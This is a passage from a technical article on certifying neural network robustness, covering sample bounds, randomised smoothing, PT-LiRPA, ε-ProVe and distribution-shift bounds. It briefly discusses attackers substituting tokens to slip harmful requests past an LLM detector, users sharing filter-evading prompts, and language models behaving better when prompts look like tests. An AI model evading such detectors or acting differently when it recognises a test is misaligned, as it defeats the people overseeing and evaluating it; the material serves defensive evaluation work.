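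Their proof can be illustrated with inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions and a true rule that is linear. With 5,000 examples, a learner cannot reliably distinguish two linear rules that disagree on one input in 500,000. For at least one of these rules, it will therefore, nearly half the time, produce a classifier that is wrong on about one input in a million. From at least 99 per cent of inputs, an attacker can reach one of these errors by moving the input at most 7.1 units, which is a short distance in 3,072 dimensions, where a typical input has length 55. In four times as many dimensions, with the attacker's range still 13 per cent of the typical length, the learner would need more than 10²⁹ examples to prevent this.

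Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem also holds for this problem, but it is useless there. Practically every input is within 7.1 units of the boundary of any linear rule through the centre, so an attacker can push it across. R(h) is therefore close to 1 for every such rule, including the true one, and being within ε of the best robust error guarantees nothing. Diochnos and colleagues note more generally that results of this type leave open how good the best classifier is.

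The best robust error can also be large for a simpler reason. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are both within distance ρ of some third image, any classifier makes a robust error on at least one of them, no matter how much data it was trained on.

### Allowing some tolerance in the radius

Before 2026, one way to avoid the exponential bound was to weaken the requirement on the learner. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023) compare the learner's robust error at radius ρ with the lowest robust error the family can achieve at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)ρ. They argue that a developer loses little by accepting this comparison, because nobody knows the right radius exactly.

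Ashtiani and colleagues (2025) give a simple learner for the case where some member of the family is perfectly robust at the larger radius. The learner trains one robust minimiser at that radius, then classifies each input by the minimiser's majority answer over a ball of radius γρ around it. This smoothing removes isolated flaws like those in the family with d = 1, because single points take up no volume in the ball. It also makes the learner improper, and they prove that learners restricted to the family can fail even with tolerance.

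The best sample-size bound for tolerant learning contained a term of order d × n × log(1 + 1/γ)/ε. For n = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, the factor multiplying d/ε is about 7,400. The 2026 bounds remove this factor and need no tolerance. The tolerant learner still has a practical advantage because it trains one classifier instead of a large collection.

### What it takes to use the theorem

Exact binomial bagging needs 2^N training runs, which is impossible for any realistic N. Training on a random selection of subsets is enough, and Montasser's version needs only about d* + ln(1/δ) runs, which can run in parallel. But Montasser also proves that, for some families, any learner that uses a robust minimiser as a black box needs at least d* runs. With fewer, its robust error can exceed 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. By contrast, ordinary learning needs a vote of only three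 classifiers.

For d = 10, this can require 2,047 training runs. Linear classifiers need far fewer, because their d* is close to d. The 20-layer image network, whose VC dimension was estimated at 68 million, would need tens of millions of runs even if d* equalled d.

Each run must also find a true robust minimiser. The attack used in adversarial training may miss perturbed training images that the network misclassifies, and the fourth step of the proof then fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks improves their robustness in practice.

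The theorem covers a vote built by a particular procedure, so it does not certify a network that someone has already trained. Its bound, like other VC bounds, is vacuous for large networks at realistic sample sizes.

A tester can certify a finished network with far fewer examples by running a sound verifier on fresh random inputs, as in design (c). For a bagged classifier, the verifier would have to analyse the combined vote of many networks.

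## Why random samples do not rule out the worst perturbation

A tester could save money by replacing the sound verifier with random perturbations of each input. But the test would no longer support claims about every perturbation, because failing inputs can make up a tiny fraction of the perturbation set and still be easy to find by other means.

Suppose an input consists of 100 numbers, each of which may rise or fall by at most 1, and the network fails exactly when none of them falls. If the changes are drawn independently and uniformly at random, each number has a 1/2 chance of not falling, so a draw causes a failure with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A tester who had made a billion draws every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 3,000 of seeing a failure.

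An attacker who can compute gradients may need only one step. Suppose the network adds up how far each number is below its original value and fails when the total is zero. At any starting point, the gradient of this total shows which numbers are below their original values. Raising each of those by 1 brings it to at least its original value, which puts the input in the failing cube. If the total were constant everywhere outside the cube, the gradient there would be zero and the attacker would do no better than the tester.

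A certificate from clean random draws would be correct for this network because its violation probability is far below any practical tolerance. ResNet18 showed the same contrast. It withstood most random noise, but AutoAttack made it fail on every image.

### An attacker can try more than once

Even an attacker with no search method benefits from repetition. If the violation probability is ε, the chance that at least one of k random inputs fails is

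1 − (1 − ε)^k.

A certificate with a tolerance of ε = 0.001 allows an attacker up to a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 random tries. The true chance is lower if v is below ε.

To limit the attacker to a 1 per cent chance of success in 1,000 tries, the tester has to certify a tolerance of about 0.00001. At δ = 0.05, this takes about 300,000 clean draws, or 300 for each of the attacker's tries. The number of draws grows in proportion to the number of tries, so the same 1 per cent limit over a million tries takes about 300 million draws. A service can limit the number of queries per user, but an attacker with a copy of the network can try as many inputs as computing time allows.

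This arithmetic applies only if the attacker samples from the same distribution as the tester. The certificate does not limit the success of an attacker who searches for failures or samples from a different distribution.

### Small probability, large distance

Engineers face the same problem in reachability analysis, which works out where a system such as a robot could be after a given time. They draw starting states at random, simulate the system from each one and fit a set to the endpoints. The usual guarantee bounds the probability that a new endpoint falls outside the fitted set.

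Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, point out that the fitted set can satisfy this guarantee and still miss a thin spike or a separate island far from every sample. They therefore measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. A small missed probability implies a small Hausdorff distance only under further assumptions. They make three:

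- The set of starting states is thick. Every point in it belongs to a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set, which excludes spikes and cusps. (The formal condition is somewhat stronger.)
- The dynamics are Lipschitz. The velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states, so over a time T two trajectories move apart by a factor of at most e^(LT).
- The sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere in the starting set.

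Together these assumptions give every neighbourhood of a reachable state a minimum probability. If s is at most r₀, a ball of radius s around a starting state contains a ball of radius s/2 that lies inside the starting set. At least a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the larger ball is therefore in the set, where n is the number of dimensions. Any trajectory that begins within e^(−LT)r of a starting state ends within r of that state's endpoint. So if R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, the neighbourhood of radius r around any reachable state has probability at least ρ(r / (2e^(LT)R))ⁿ.

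Enough samples will therefore put an endpoint near every reachable state. The upper bound is

N ≥ (1/ρ) × (4e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ × (n ln(8e^(LT)R/r) + ln(1/δ)).

With that many samples, every reachable state is within r of a sampled endpoint with probability at least 1 − δ. For a small Hausdorff distance, the fitted set must also not extend far beyond the true one, which depends on the fitting method. Drawing a ball of radius h around each endpoint overshoots by at most h, whereas a convex hull fills in any holes and gaps.

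Liu and colleagues also prove a minimax lower bound, which applies to every method that works from independent samples. If

N < ½ × (e^(LT)R / (2r))ⁿ × ln(1/(2δ)),

then for any such method there is a system that meets all three assumptions and on which the method's error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. The proof constructs two systems whose reachable sets are more than 2r apart but whose samples are hard to tell apart. No estimate can be within r of both sets, so a method that was accurate on both would also be a reliable way to distinguish them.

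For n = 10, R/r = 10, T = 0 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is ½ × 5¹⁰ × ln 10, or about 11 million samples. This bound applies if r₀ is, for example, a quarter of R. At T = 0 nothing has moved, so the samples are needed just to learn the shape of a ten-dimensional set to within a tenth of its radius. Each extra dimension multiplies the bound by five. If LT = 1, the ten-dimensional bound is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. By contrast, certifying one fixed claim at ε = 0.001 takes 2,995 samples in any number of dimensions.

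Eleven million samples are necessary in the worst case, but they may not be sufficient. The upper bound for the same problem with uniform sampling is about 5 × 10¹⁷ samples. Liu and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is correct when n is fixed and r shrinks. However, the constants differ by a factor of 2 × 8ⁿ, or about two billion in ten dimensions.

### Choosing the samples adversarially

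The lower bound does not apply when an engineer uses earlier results to choose the next starting state. Liu and colleagues tested one such method, adversarial sampling, which uses the endpoints found so far to look for starting states that would reveal more of the set's shape. They compared it with uniform sampling on simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, and counted every simulated endpoint towards the budget. Each joint adds two dimensions to the state, its angle and its speed.

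They report how fast the Hausdorff error falls as the sample grows. Their fitted slopes imply the following costs of halving the error.

| State dimensions | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times as many samples | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

Liu and colleagues' figures are more favourable to adversarial sampling than their conclusion, which is that it improves the constants but not the scaling. If only the constants had improved, halving the error would still multiply the number of samples needed by the same factor, but in eight dimensions that factor fell by more than half. The factor still tripled between four and eight dimensions, so adversarial sampling did not remove the growth with dimension. The experiments covered only three small robot arms, so they cannot show whether the advantage lasts in higher dimensions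 or at smaller errors.

### Filling the gaps with a Lipschitz constant

A limit on how fast the network's output can change allows conclusions about untested inputs. Suppose a network's safety score must stay above zero, and that changing every input number by at most t changes the score by at most Kt. If the score at a tested point is s, no input within s/K of that point in every coordinate can fail. If these regions around the tested points together cover the whole perturbation set, the set contains no failure.

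For example, suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, K is 5 and every tested score is above 0.5. Each test then covers a cube with sides of 0.2. With three inputs, a regular grid of 125 points covers the whole input space. With ten inputs the grid has 9.8 million points, and with 100 it has about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

Random draws cover the space less efficiently than a grid because they leave gaps. One way to guarantee coverage for three inputs is to divide the space into 1,000 cubes with sides of 0.1 and require a draw in each. By the union bound, this takes about 9,900 random draws at δ = 0.05, roughly 80 times as many as the grid.

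K must be valid over the entire perturbation set. An engineer can compute a valid K by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between its inputs, but for deep networks the product is usually far too large to be useful. Estimating K from the steepest slope in a sample has the same problem as sampling perturbations, because the network may be steepest where nobody sampled.

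### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the need to cover the perturbation set by certifying a different classifier, the one that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a copy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. At any perturbed image a distance d away, the probability of that label is at least

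Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, so no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the vote.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive this formula from a packing problem. Each noisy copy has one probability under noise centred on the original image and another under noise centred on the perturbed image. The worst possible base classifier gives the winning label to the copies whose second probability is smallest relative to the first, until their first probabilities add up to p. For Gaussian noise, those copies fill a half-space whose boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the original image and d/σ fewer from the perturbed one. The noise has the same shape in every direction, so one set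 of noisy copies of the original image covers perturbations in all directions, including untested ones.

The sample size limits the radius. If the base classifier gives the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies, the tester can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, at a risk of 0.001 (usually written α). This gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A million copies that all agree raise the radius to 4.35σ, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 3.8σ is 0.95. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a small colour photograph, alters each by about 4 brightness levels out of 255.

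### A million noisy copies of a prompt

Chen and colleagues apply smoothing to text. They certify a detector, a language model instructed to decide whether a request is harmful, but not the model that answers the request. One kind of noise hides each token with probability β. The smoothed detector's score is the share of noisy copies that the detector flags.

If an attacker substitutes d tokens, the noisy copies of the old and new prompts look alike only when the noise happens to hide all d of them, which has probability β^d. In the worst case, the detector misses every copy that shows a substituted token. If it flags the original's copies with probability p, the score after the attack is therefore at least

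p − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.1 and two substitutions, even p = 1 guarantees a score of only 0.01. The detector therefore needs a very low threshold to certify anything. Chen and colleagues use 0.000046, so the detector has to reject a prompt if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful.

For each of 50 harmful requests, they drew a million noisy copies and computed a separate 99 per cent Clopper–Pearson bound. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.00 tokens when the noise hid tokens and 2.02 when it replaced them with random ones. With Vicuna-7B, a smaller model, it was about 1. By their annotation, an attacker could change an average of 2.12 tokens before a request might stop being harmful, so the GPT-4o results leave little room for improvement on these short requests.

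In a second setting, padding was appended to each request and everything after the first ten tokens was smoothed. With β = 0.25 and Llama-3-8B as the detector, the radius rose to between 6.4 and 6.6 tokens. This radius covers substitutions within the smoothed part, but not insertions, deletions or suffixes of arbitrary length.

The threshold affects these results far more than the sample size does. For the noise that hides tokens, cutting the number of copies from a million to 10,000 would lower the average radius from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduces that average to zero, because one substitution brings the guaranteed score just below β.

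Certifying one detector on 50 requests with one kind of noise takes 50 million runs, or one million per request. At 100 runs a second, each request would take nearly three hours. The main experiment combined four detectors with three kinds of noise, which brings the total to 600 million runs.

Using the certified detector also takes a lot of computation. If an attack lowers a prompt's score to the threshold, a user needs about 65,000 noisy copies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one flag. A system that checks only one noisy copy per prompt takes less computation, but its certified detection rate is 0.0046 per cent.

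### PT-LiRPA: sampled bounds inside a formal verifier

Many formal verifiers first compute an interval for each neuron that contains every value it can take over the perturbation set. If a ReLU's interval includes both negative and positive values, the verifier replaces the ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. Wide intervals make these lines loose, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer until the verifier cannot determine whether the property holds.

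*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which replaces these intervals with the smallest and largest values each neuron takes in a random sample. In the paper's small example, the true output ranges from −33 to about 18.9, and a standard relaxation called CROWN gives −42 to 24.3. With intervals from 10,000 samples, PT-LiRPA gives −34.4 to 24.2.

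On seven networks that classify digits or small photographs, PT-LiRPA certified noise radii 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's, averaged over ten images per network. Its radii were larger than randomised smoothing's on six of the networks, by a factor of up to 2.26. On the other, a seven-layer network that classifies photographs, smoothing reached 0.0063 and PT-LiRPA reached 0.0047. Smoothing certifies the voting classifier, while PT-LiRPA certifies the original network, so their radii are guarantees for different models.

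PT-LiRPA also settled competition tasks that a leading verifier did not decide within the time limit, six out of 24 in one set and two out of 72 in another. Total running time on these two sets fell by more than two thirds. PT-LiRPA gave the same answers as the verifier on two easier sets.

All eight newly settled tasks came out as robust. A sample can miss a neuron's extreme values, which makes the intervals too narrow and a "robust" answer more likely. The formal verifier reached no verdict on these eight tasks, so the comparison cannot show whether the new answers are right.

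### Does PT-LiRPA depend on an input distribution?

Marzari and colleagues' method, PT-LiRPA, draws its inputs uniformly from the perturbation set, and its first guarantee covers a fraction of that set measured by the same uniform distribution. They write that their approach, unlike related ones, "does not rely on specific input distributions", but this is true of the distribution of each neuron's values, which the user does not need to know because the method is based on Wilks's tolerance limits.

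That guarantee is weak because the method has to divide the allowed error among all the neurons. For a network with 2,000 neurons and 350,000 samples for each, the guarantee covers only about 93 per cent of perturbations at 99 per cent confidence. A tester who ran the network on 350,000 perturbations and saw no failures could certify more than 99.998 per cent.

The case for PT-LiRPA therefore depends on a second guarantee, which covers the whole perturbation set. It widens each interval by an amount based on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Suppose the probability that a neuron's value lies within t of its true minimum is proportional to t^a for small t. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest sampled values, then

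((Y₁ − minimum) / (Y₂ − minimum))^a

is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in large samples. To contain the minimum with probability 1 − p, the interval must extend below Y₁ by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1).

The paper prints the exponent as −a instead of −1/a, which appears to be a mistake. For p = 0.01 and a = 10, the formula above extends the interval by about 995 times the gap between Y₁ and Y₂, while the printed one extends it by about 9 times. If the software uses the printed exponent, its intervals are too narrow for most image networks, because a tends to grow with the number of inputs. In the small example, the widened range for the output ended at 18.83, slightly below the true maximum.

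Even with the right exponent, the result holds only in the limit of large samples, and a uniform sample must contain some information about the extreme. If a neuron's value jumps only inside the cube that fills 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the box, the sample will almost certainly miss the jump, and the correction will extrapolate from the neuron's ordinary values. The linear relaxation adds some slack, which may be enough to cover the error but is not guaranteed to be.

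The stated confidence also allows for only one interval computation per neuron, but the program recomputes the intervals whenever it tries a new radius or splits the region. In the radius experiments, it did this 12 to 25 times per image on average. If each computation carries a 1 per cent risk, adding the risks guarantees only that the total is at most 12 to 25 per cent.

### ε-ProVe: a map of mostly safe boxes

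*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, describes ε-ProVe, an earlier tool from the same group that finds where in the input space a network is safe. The tool draws 3,500 random points in a box and labels the box safe if all of them pass, or unsafe if all fail. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half in the same way, down to a minimum size.

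On a network for aircraft collision avoidance, the method returned 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. The boxes cover 97.5 per cent of the input region, and an estimated 99.25 per cent of the region is safe. On a small two-input network, the method found boxes covering 43.7 per cent of the region in 0.3 seconds. An exact count took over three hours and gave a safe share of 44.5 per cent. An engineer can use the boxes to decide where a network needs retraining, which a single violation probability would not show.

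A box that ε-ProVe labels safe can still contain unsafe inputs. At the settings in these experiments, the theorem guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of each safe box is unsafe. An attacker who tried 200 random inputs in a box at that limit would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one unsafe input. For two networks, ε-ProVe labelled the entire region safe, and the researchers used a formal verifier to confirm that it contained no violations, which the 3,500 samples alone could not have established.

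### Whether a probabilistic bound is a robustness certificate

Researchers use the word "certificate" both for bounds on a violation probability and for guarantees against every perturbation. This wider use can be defended. Marzari and colleagues point out that a probabilistic bound shows how likely failures are, and that formal methods give no useful information about perturbations beyond the radius they can certify. For a camera exposed to sensor noise, the violation probability is also more relevant than the worst case. Researchers already call smoothing a certified defence even though its radius may be wrong with probability α, and formal verifiers have also returned incorrect answers in competition.

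The opposing case starts from the definition of robustness in research on adversarial examples, where a network is robust at an input if no allowed perturbation makes it fail. Random draws can miss a failing input that an attacker finds in a single step. Liu and colleagues warn that a certificate for a reachable set can be wrong if the samples miss a region of small probability. A buyer who reads "certified robust" is unlikely to ask which noise distribution the tester used.

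The narrower use is better when the threat is an attacker. The comparison with smoothing doesn't support the wider use. In smoothing, α is the risk that an unlucky sample produced a false claim, but the claim covers every perturbation within the radius. A bound on the violation probability allows some perturbations to fail even when the sample is representative. The name should therefore include the tolerance and the distribution. For example, ε-ProVe's boxes could be labelled "at most 0.5 per cent unsafe under uniform sampling".

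## What happens to the guarantee when the inputs change

A bound such as "at most 0.5 per cent unsafe under uniform sampling" holds for inputs drawn from the stated distribution, but the inputs a model receives in use rarely follow it exactly. *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013) gives speech recognition and language processing as fields where training and test data may follow different distributions. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what has changed.

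| Failure | Example | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the inputs change, but each input keeps its correct answer | A car's camera moves from a dry city to a rainy one | The bound weakens with the distance between the two distributions |
| Conditional shift: the same inputs get different correct answers | A website bans comments that it used to allow | The bound weakens by the share of inputs affected |
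| Dependent samples | The tester uses 299 consecutive video frames | The sample never supported the stated bound |
| Inputs chosen in response to the model | Users share a prompt that gets past a filter | The bound covers only the traffic that still resembles the test |
| A changed model | An assistant keeps notes from earlier sessions | The bound covers a different function |
| Test recognition | A language model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test | The bound may be true for tests and far too low for real use |

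### Two bounds on the increase

Let P be the sampling distribution, Q the distribution in deployment and V the violation set. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Since V is an event,

Q(V) ≤ P(V) + TV ≤ ε + TV.

The second inequality fails only if the original certificate was false, so δ stays the same. If the property refers to a correct answer, P and Q must be distributions over input-answer pairs.

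The density ratio gives another bound. If no event is more than B times as probable in deployment as in the test, then

Q(V) ≤ B × P(V) ≤ Bε.

For one real change in traffic, the density ratio gives a much tighter bound than TV. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that return a prediction only when it seems reliable enough. One of its data sets, CLINC, consists of short requests to a digital assistant. Requests that the assistant doesn't support make up 6.25 per cent of the paper's evaluation pool and 18.18 per cent of the official test set. If the mix of requests within the supported and unsupported groups stays the same, TV is 0.1818 − 0.0625, or 0.119, and B is 0.1818/0.0625, or 2.9. A violation probability certified at 1 per cent on the first mixture is then at most 12.9 per cent on the second by the TV bound, but at most 2.9 per cent by the density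 ratio.

At a tolerance of 25 per cent the order reverses, with a TV bound of 37 per cent and a density-ratio bound of 73 per cent. The density ratio is more useful for rare failures because it multiplies a small tolerance, whereas TV adds the same amount to every tolerance. To guarantee 1 per cent on the new mixture, a tester could use the density ratio and certify 0.34 per cent on the old one, which takes 870 clean draws instead of 299 at δ = 0.05. No number of draws would be enough under the TV bound, because it adds 12 percentage points however small the certified tolerance is.

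B is finite only if every input that can occur in deployment could also have occurred in the test. The reverse condition, that every test input could occur in deployment, is not enough. In *Advanced Machine Learning*, Mohri describes sample bias correction, a problem in which the sampled inputs lie within the range of the deployment inputs and the correct answers stay the same. B can still be infinite there, because deployment may include inputs that the sample could never contain. For example, if 5 per cent of users start writing in a language that was absent from the test, B is infinite. The TV bound still applies and adds 5 percentage points, which is the actual increase if the model fails on every request in the new language.

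### Blohm and colleagues' shift theorem

Blohm and colleagues certify a conditional claim, the share of confident predictions with too little robustness, and a shift weakens it twice. A sample that is an ε-net for P is an (ε + TV)-net for Q, so the probability of a counterexample may rise to ε + TV. The proportion of images that reach the required confidence may also fall, from p_min to p_min − TV. Dividing one by the other gives their bound for the new distribution:

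(ε + TV) / (p_min − TV).

A tighter bound is possible. Confident images are either counterexamples or robust. A shift can add at most TV to the probability of counterexamples and take at most TV from the probability of robust images. If it does both in full, the total probability of confident images stays the same. The share of counterexamples among them is therefore at most (ε + TV)/p_min. The table uses the settings of their stricter experiments, ε = 10⁻⁴ and p_min = 0.01.

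| TV | Blohm and colleagues' bound | Tightened bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.005 | Vacuous | 0.51 |

If one image in a thousand comes from a new source, the total variation distance can reach 0.001, and a distance of that size makes the certified share about eleven or twelve times as large. The claim is this sensitive because it concerns failures within a group that may contain only 1 per cent of all images.

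The theorem gives no useful bound for Blohm and colleagues' own experiments, which sampled noisy photographs but tested on clean ones. A program can usually distinguish the two, so TV was probably close to 1. Most of the trials were still consistent with the original guarantee.

### One per cent less noise

A large total variation (TV) distance often reflects a difference that the model ignores. Suppose a tester certifies that the model mislabels a photograph with probability at most 1 per cent when Gaussian noise is added to it. The photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the noise on each has standard deviation σ. In deployment, the noise is 1 per cent weaker, with standard deviation 0.99σ.

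The density ratio is largest where the noise is zero, where it equals (1/0.99)^3,072, or about 2.6 × 10¹³. Multiplying the tolerance by this number gives a vacuous bound. If the noise were 1 per cent stronger instead, the ratio would have no upper limit, because it keeps growing with the size of the noise.

The TV distance between the test noise and the deployment noise is 0.31. It comes from a difference in the length of the noise patterns, treated as vectors. The average length is 55.4σ in the test and 54.9σ in deployment, and it varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. Somebody who knew σ could use the length to guess whether a pattern came from the test or from deployment, and would be right about 65 per cent of the time. Adding the TV distance to the test's bound of 1 per cent gives a bound of 32 per cent for deployment.

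The true change is likely to be much smaller than the TV bound, which must hold for every possible violation set, including sets that no plausible network would have. For example, if the classifier fails when some weighted sum of the 3,072 noise values exceeds a limit, its violation probability falls from 1 per cent to 0.94 per cent.

Solving the packing problem that Chen and colleagues used for randomised smoothing gives the exact worst set. This set consists of the noise patterns whose probability rises most from test to deployment, added until their combined probability in the test is 1 per cent. They are the patterns with the least total noise, and their combined probability in deployment is 6 per cent. The correct worst-case figure is therefore 6 per cent, not 32, and reaching it would require a network that mislabels the least noisy copies and labels all the others correctly.

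The bound tightens further when TV is measured only on what the model responds to. Blohm and colleagues prove that TV cannot grow when a function maps the inputs to something simpler, because every event about the function's outputs is also an event about its inputs. They apply this to the pair of robustness and confidence. In the noise example, the function is the weighted sum, whose two distributions have a TV of 0.005, and the bound drops to 1.5 per cent. It is hard to know which summary of the inputs determines whether the network fails. If the summary is the pass or fail result itself, TV is the change in violation probability, which is what the tester wanted to know.

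The problem gets worse as inputs contain more numbers. The same 1 per cent change in noise gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.005 for a single number, 0.31 for 3,072 numbers and 0.99 for the 150,528 numbers in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A TV of 0.99 leaves the tester with no useful general bound for the photograph, but it isn't evidence that the classifier fails on it.

### The same inputs with different correct answers

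Conditional shift changes the correct outputs for some inputs but not the distribution of inputs. Suppose a website changes its rules so that 3 per cent of comments, all previously acceptable, are now forbidden. A filter with a certified error rate of 1 per cent may now have an error rate of 4 per cent. The distribution of comments is the same, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the TV is 0, but the joint distribution of comments and correct verdicts has changed, with a TV of 0.03.

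Priye and colleagues simulated both kinds of shift on CLINC. In the first, they raised the share of unsupported requests to 30 per cent without changing the requests within each group. A system designed to be right on at least 90 per cent of the requests it answered was then right on only 75.3 per cent. If the original share was 6.25 per cent, as in the evaluation pool, errors could become up to 4.8 times as common and correct answers could fall to 0.75 times their old frequency. The error rate could then reach 42 per cent, well above the observed 24.7 per cent.

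In the second simulation, they turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors and left the requests unchanged. Reweighting the old sample can correct for the first kind of shift, with some drawbacks, but here the requests give no information about how to reweight.

Conditional shift cannot affect a property that depends only on the input and the model, such as the requirement that the model's label not change under noise. It can affect the requirement that the label be right, because an input that passes will fail if its correct label changes.

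### Why a finite VC dimension does not help by itself

A uniform guarantee covers every claim in a family, but only for inputs from one distribution. Zhao (2024) presents the standard VC bound for the case where the source distribution, which supplies the training data, is the same as the target distribution, on which the model is used. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, use VC dimension to cover every threshold at which a program might stop searching for a better solution. Their guarantee is also for new problems from the distribution they sampled.

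The guarantee can fail when the inputs change, even for a family of classifiers with VC dimension 1. Each classifier in this example answers "yes" to numbers below some threshold and "no" to the rest. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the deployment inputs between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is always "yes". A learner may choose a threshold of 1, which fits any number of training examples perfectly but is wrong on every deployment input.

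Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, writes out a bound that adds the missing terms. Let ĥ be the classifier with the fewest errors on n labelled source examples, and d the VC dimension of the family it comes from. With high probability, the target error of ĥ is at most the sum of four terms:

1. The lowest target error of any classifier in the family.
2. The cost of learning from a finite sample, 2C√(d/n), where C is a constant.
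3. Twice the average change in the probability of a "yes" label, taken over source inputs.
4. Twice the TV distance between the two input distributions.

More source data reduces only the second term. The third term is conditional shift and the fourth is covariate shift. Both are doubled because the proof converts between source error and target error twice, once for ĥ and once for the best classifier it is compared with.

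TV is also hard to estimate. If P is uniform over a trillion images and Q is uniform over a random half of them, TV is 0.5. But a tester who draws a thousand images from each will almost certainly see no image twice, just as if P and Q were identical. Without further assumptions, no analysis of those images can tell the two cases apart.

### Ben-David and colleagues' bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues replaced TV with a distance that samples can reveal. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), they compare P and Q only on events that matter to the family of classifiers. For every classifier h in the family,

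target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ.

D is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability that two classifiers from the family disagree. It is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence. λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Let g be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. When h is wrong on a target input, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of g plus the probability of disagreement under Q.
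2. The probability of disagreement under Q exceeds that under P by at most D.
3. When h and g disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. The probability of disagreement under P is therefore at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, D, and the two errors of g, which together make λ.

| Term | What it measures | What a tester needs to estimate it |
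|---|---|---|
| Source error | How often h is wrong on the sampled distribution | Labelled source examples |
| D | How differently the two distributions treat disagreements within the family | Unlabelled inputs from both, and a finite VC dimension |
| λ | Whether one classifier could do well on both | Labelled target examples |

D can be far smaller than TV. For the photograph with 1 per cent less noise, the TV distance over all 3,072 values was 0.31. Whether two linear classifiers disagree depends on only two weighted sums of those noise values, so for the family of linear classifiers D is at most the TV distance between the joint distributions of the two sums at the two noise levels, which is 0.007.

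Here, finite VC dimension does help, because it guarantees that the disagreements in a large enough sample resemble those in the distribution. The sample may have to be very large, however. With m unlabelled inputs from each side, the 2010 paper adds

4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

to the estimate of D. Linear classifiers on 3,072 numbers have d = 3,073, and with a million images from each side this addition is about 1.2, which makes the bound vacuous. Computing the estimate is also hard. It amounts to finding the pair of classifiers whose disagreements best separate the two samples, and a search that misses the best pair gives a figure that is too low to be safe.

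λ is the most difficult term because measuring it takes labelled examples from deployment, and a tester who had those could measure the target error of h directly. In practice, people usually assume that λ is small. Using a smaller family doesn't solve the problem. If the family contains only h, then D is 0, but λ is the source error plus the target error of h, so the inequality becomes trivial.

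### When no method can transfer the guarantee

Mohri cites a second 2010 paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, for negative results. In it, Ben-David and other colleagues ask whether a learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs could do without one of these terms. They prove that neither a small λ nor similar input distributions is enough without the other, even if every input keeps its correct answer.

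The threshold example illustrates the first result. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" between 0 and 1, and either always "yes" or always "no" between 1 and 2. A threshold of 2 is perfect on both ranges in the first case, and a threshold of 1 is perfect in the second, so λ is 0 in both. But the labelled data all come from the first range and are identical in the two cases, so whatever the learner does, its error rate on the second range will be at least one half in one of the cases.

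For the second result, imagine 1,000 points in a row, with source inputs drawn from the odd-numbered points and target inputs from the even-numbered ones. Two thresholds disagree on an unbroken stretch of the row, and any stretch contains almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so D is 0.002. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" at every odd point, and either "yes" at every even point or "no" at every even point. The learner's data would be the same in both cases, but a classifier that always answers "yes" would have a target error of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In the second case λ is close to 1, but the learner cannot discover this.

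The same argument applies to a tester who wants to certify a finished model. Source labels and unlabelled target inputs are compatible with a target error rate of either 0 or 1, so a valid certificate requires either an assumption about the missing target labels or new labels.

### Samples that depend on one another

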